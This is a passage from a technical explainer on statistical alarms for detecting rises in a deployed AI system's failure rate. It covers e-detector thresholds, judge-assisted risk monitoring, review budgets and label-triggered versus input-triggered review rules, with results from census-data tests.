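This figure leaves out how far the last failure pushes the wealth past the threshold. When that excess is included, Cao's upper bound on the average delay is about 702 labels, whatever happened before the rise. Cao also proves that, for high thresholds, no alarm with the finite-window guarantee can be much faster than $\log A/h$.

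The table shows how the delay depends on the size of the rise, with the best bet for each.

| Risk after the rise | Labels needed | Days at 100 reviews a day | Failures in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 13,900 | 139 | about 83,500 |
| 7.5% | about 2,400 | 24 | about 18,000 |
| 10% | about 670 | 7 | about 6,700 |
| 20% | about 100 | 1 | about 2,000 |

Small rises do more damage before the alarm than large ones, because the delay grows much faster than the failure rate falls.

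The operator doesn't know the size of the rise in advance, but can split each new bettor's money equally among eight bets. If one of them is close to the best bet, splitting the money delays detection by at most about $(\log 8)/h$ labels, or about 100 labels in the 10% case. An average of e-detectors is still an e-detector, but Shin and colleagues warn that picking the most successful bet in hindsight generally does not give one.

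Lowering the threshold to 100,000 would trigger the alarm only about a day earlier, and the guarantee would then allow false alarms ten times as often.

The operator could also keep the earlier guarantee of at most a 5% chance of *ever* raising a false alarm by having the $j$-th bettor start with $1/(j(j+1))$ units instead of one. These amounts add up to 1, so Ville's inequality applies and the threshold is 20. But a bettor who joins after 200 good days, or 20,000 reviews, starts with one 400-millionth of a unit and needs about 1,100 labels to reach 20. After 2,000 good days, the alarm takes about 1,330 labels. As Shin and colleagues point out, the delay under this guarantee typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so it has no upper limit.

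### Adding a judge's predictions

An automated judge might shorten the delay by making each day's estimate more precise. *Prediction-powered risk monitoring*, by Zhang and colleagues, adds such a judge to supervised risk monitoring, an earlier method that compares the running average of the risk with a baseline from before launch. The new method keeps the same rule for raising an alarm, but at each step it replaces the average loss of the labelled outputs with a prediction-powered estimate, using recent past data to set the estimate's tuning factor $\eta$.

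Each step in their experiments had one labelled and 15 unlabelled items. In the first test, the researchers monitored an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the pictures, and used a larger network as the judge that supplied the predictions. The running average passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with the judge and about step 800 without it, so using the judge cut the delay by a fifth. When the classifier's own confidence replaced the larger network as the judge, the corresponding alarms came at about steps 760 and 790. A monitor with no labels never raised an alarm during the test.

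The second test monitored a small language model answering exam-style questions, which became much harder from step 200. The running average passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the judge and about step 530 without it.

Better judges gave earlier alarms. With tuning, the average alarm came at step 509 for the weakest of five judges, a small open model, and at step 450 for the strongest, GPT-4.1. Compared with taking every judge's predictions at face value, tuning made the average alarm come about 20 steps earlier for the two weakest judges and 11 steps earlier for the strongest.

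These savings are modest, and the experiments permitted a 25% chance of a false alarm, of which 20% went to the live bound. Zhang and colleagues also derive a condition for when a judge helps at all. If the risk is too high from the first step, the approximate delay without a judge is

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda\Delta-\psi(\lambda)\,v},$$

where $\delta$ is the error permitted for the live bound, $\Delta$ is the gap between the risk and the limit, $v$ is the variance of each step's estimate, and $\lambda$ and $\psi$ are as in the earlier bound by Howard and colleagues. A judge can lower $v$. But it also widens the range of possible estimates from $[0,1]$ to $[-\eta,1+\eta]$, and the bound requires values between 0 and 1. The monitor therefore has to shrink everything by a factor of $1+2\eta$, including the gap $\Delta$.

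When failures are uncommon, this shrinking can lengthen the delay by more than the judge shortens it. Suppose the limit is 5%, the risk is 10%, there are 99 unlabelled conversations for each labelled one, and the judge flags 10% of conversations. Suppose also that its flags are about as informative as in the running example, and so reduce the variance by about 20%. With the best $\lambda$ in each case and the $\eta$ that minimises the variance, the formula gives a delay about 7% longer than without the judge. Even a perfect judge would shorten the delay by only about 37%. An operator should therefore calculate the delay for their own failure rate before adding a judge to this kind of alarm.

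### The wait for the next label

A monitor that always reviews 1% of conversations takes a week to collect 670 labels. It could be much faster if it reviewed few conversations until there were signs of a rise in failures, and many after that. Cao studies how much this can help when the review budget applies only before the change, so that the monitor may review every conversation afterwards. The 670 labels could then come from 670 consecutive conversations, which the assistant handles in about an hour and a half.

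This doesn't help a team that can review only 100 conversations a day, because the team still needs a week to collect 670 labels. The faster alarms described below require extra reviewers at short notice.

Such a monitor first has to notice that something is wrong. Cao proves that if it decides when to review using only past labels, its worst-case average delay satisfies

$$D\;\ge\;\frac{\log A}{h}+\frac1b-\text{smaller terms},$$

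where $b$ is the review rate before the change. In the example, the two main terms are 670 and 100 conversations. If the update instead made half of all answers fail, about 17 labels would be enough evidence, and the wait of 100 conversations would dominate.

The extra term arises because such a rule gets no new data between reviews, so the next review comes at the same time whether or not the risk has risen. At a 1% review rate, the gaps between reviews average about 99 conversations, and in the worst case the rise comes just after a review. If the rise came at a random time and the reviews were evenly spaced, the average wait would be half as long.

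The rule can't avoid the wait by raising an alarm during the gap. A safe system would produce the same data in that period, so the finite-window guarantee limits how often the rule can raise an alarm then. Once the first new label has arrived, each further conversation adds at most $h$ to the average evidence, and an alarm needs about $\log A$. Cao shows that the wait for the label and the time needed to gather this evidence add together, by averaging both over the same set of possible change times.

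A long average time to a false alarm would not be enough for this proof. Consider a monitor that chooses at random once, at the start. With probability 1% it reviews every conversation, with an alarm threshold of $100A$, and otherwise it raises an alarm immediately. Its average review rate is 1% and its average time to a false alarm is at least $A$. If it has not raised an alarm by the end of the first conversation, it is reviewing everything and never has to wait for a label. But it is useless, because 99% of the time it raises a false alarm immediately.

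The bound applies in the limit of high thresholds and low review rates. With a threshold of $10^6$ and a review rate of 1%, the smaller terms can exceed 100 conversations, so the formula shows how the delay grows but doesn't give a reliable minimum for the assistant. Nobody knows whether a rule based only on labels can reach the bound. Cao's rule reviews every output until the labels suggest the system is safe, then pauses. If a burst of reviews averages about four labels while the system is safe, a 1% budget requires pauses of about 400 outputs. In a synthetic test, the fastest of 12 such rules took $33/b$ to $39/b$ longer than full review.

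### Letting the inputs trigger reviews

The monitor sees every conversation, labeled or not, so a change in what users ask could prompt reviews before the next scheduled label. Cao's input-triggered rule compares the average features of each block of a few hundred outputs with those from before launch. If they differ enough, people review every output in the next block. The cutoff is set so that ordinary data trigger reviews about as often as the review budget allows. Only labels count as evidence for an alarm, so a harmless change in the inputs cannot raise one by itself.

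In a model where a harmful change shifts normally distributed inputs by a fixed amount, this rule's delay is close to $\log A/h$. Using the inputs therefore shortens the delay by about $1/b$ outputs or more. If the change does not shift the inputs, the lower bound with the extra wait applies to every rule, including those that use the inputs.

Older designs combine inputs and labels in other ways. *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2021) is designed to keep a current estimate of a model's accuracy, rather than to raise an alarm with a false-alarm guarantee. It obtains labels in regular batches and estimates how well an input-anomaly signal predicts changes in accuracy. If the signal proves reliable and suggests that accuracy is stable, MLDemon lengthens the gap before the next batch.

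The theory behind MLDemon assumes that the data change gradually, by at most $\Delta$ per output. Estimating accuracy to within $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, and the estimate stays that accurate for roughly $\varepsilon/\Delta$ outputs, so the required review rate is about $\Delta/\varepsilon^3$ labels per output. Halving the tolerated error therefore requires eight times as many labels. Ginart and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case.

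On streams of email, weather and face images, MLDemon needed up to 40% fewer labels than labelling in regular batches for the same accuracy, but it saved none on the weather data because the anomaly signal was a poor guide. Ginart and colleagues also tested an older method that requests labels only when the inputs look unusual. On the face images, where the share of people in masks rose slowly and then sharply, the older method missed the slow decline in accuracy and requested labels only near the end. Ginart and colleagues warn that such a monitor can fail silently.

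According to Cao, Drift2Act, the method in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, bases the number of labels it requests on signs of drift. It is designed to choose a response to drift, whereas Cao's method is designed to raise a valid alarm quickly.

### Tests on census data

Cao tested these rules on 2018 US census data, using a model trained on Californians to classify income. The model's error rate was 17.1% for Californians, and the limit was 20.1%. After 5,000 Californian cases, the stream switched to another state. The error rate rose to 27.8% in South Dakota, 28.0% in West Virginia and 25.4% in Montana.

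The table shows the average delay after a switch to South Dakota, with 500 runs for each entry and an alarm threshold of $10^6$. Runs without an alarm after 200,000 cases are counted as having a delay of 200,000. The second row gives the best of three label-based rules, and choosing it after seeing the results favours those rules.

| Review rule | 1% reviewed before the change | 0.5% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
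| Uniform review throughout | 82,920 | 155,557 | 195,950 |
| Best rule using past labels | 3,972 | 7,010 | 16,255 |
| Input-triggered rule | 1,156 | 1,225 | 1,293 |

Reviewing everything from the start took about 880 cases. At the 1% rate, most of the improvement over uniform review came from reviewing more after suspicious labels, which doesn't require the inputs. The inputs matter more as the budget shrinks. Across the income task and a second task about travel times, the best label-based rule took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the input-triggered rule.

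The result reverses when the error rate rises but the inputs stay the same. Cao kept the Californian inputs but flipped 15% of the model's losses at random, turning correct predictions into errors and errors into correct predictions. This raised the error rate to 27%. At a 1% budget, a label-based rule raised an alarm after 4,906 cases on average, while the input-triggered rule missed the rise in 153 of 500 runs. In a similar test on travel times with a 0.2% budget, the input-triggered rule missed it in all 500. The same problem would arise with the assistant in the earlier example of the moved registration deadline.

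A hybrid rule gives half the budget to each kind of trigger. On the income data, it was about as fast as the input-triggered rule when the inputs changed. When failures rose without a change in the inputs, it took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long as a label-based rule but detected nearly all the rises. The hybrid is therefore the better choice for an operator who can't predict what will go wrong.

Detecting small rises depended heavily on how a rule rounded its evidence scores. The rounding in Cao's original label-based rule made its scores tend to fall unless the error rate exceeded 21.9%, above the 20.1% limit. When the rate rose to 21.0%, this rule missed the rise in 472 of 500 runs, even after a million cases. A version that rounded to the nearest value and had no cap on its score missed none, with an average delay of about 103,500 cases. However, it was slower than the original to detect the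 larger rises in the three states.

Harmless changes also triggered many label requests. The model's error rate was lower in Washington, DC than in California, at 14.9%, but the inputs there looked so different that the input-triggered rule requested labels for more than 99.7% of cases. The budget had been set on Californian data, and nothing limited requests after the switch. For the assistant, a harmless change in users' questions could raise the workload from 100 reviews a day to nearly 10,000.

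Cao tried a variant that uses the extra labels to test whether the risk is below the limit. Once there is enough evidence that it is, the monitor treats the new inputs as normal and goes back to sparse reviews. In Washington, DC, this lowered the share of post-switch cases reviewed to 2.2% at the 1% budget, and to 0.7% by the end, with no false alarms in 500 runs. But if the risk rises during this test, evidence from the safe period still counts, and the monitor may accept the new inputs just as they become harmful.
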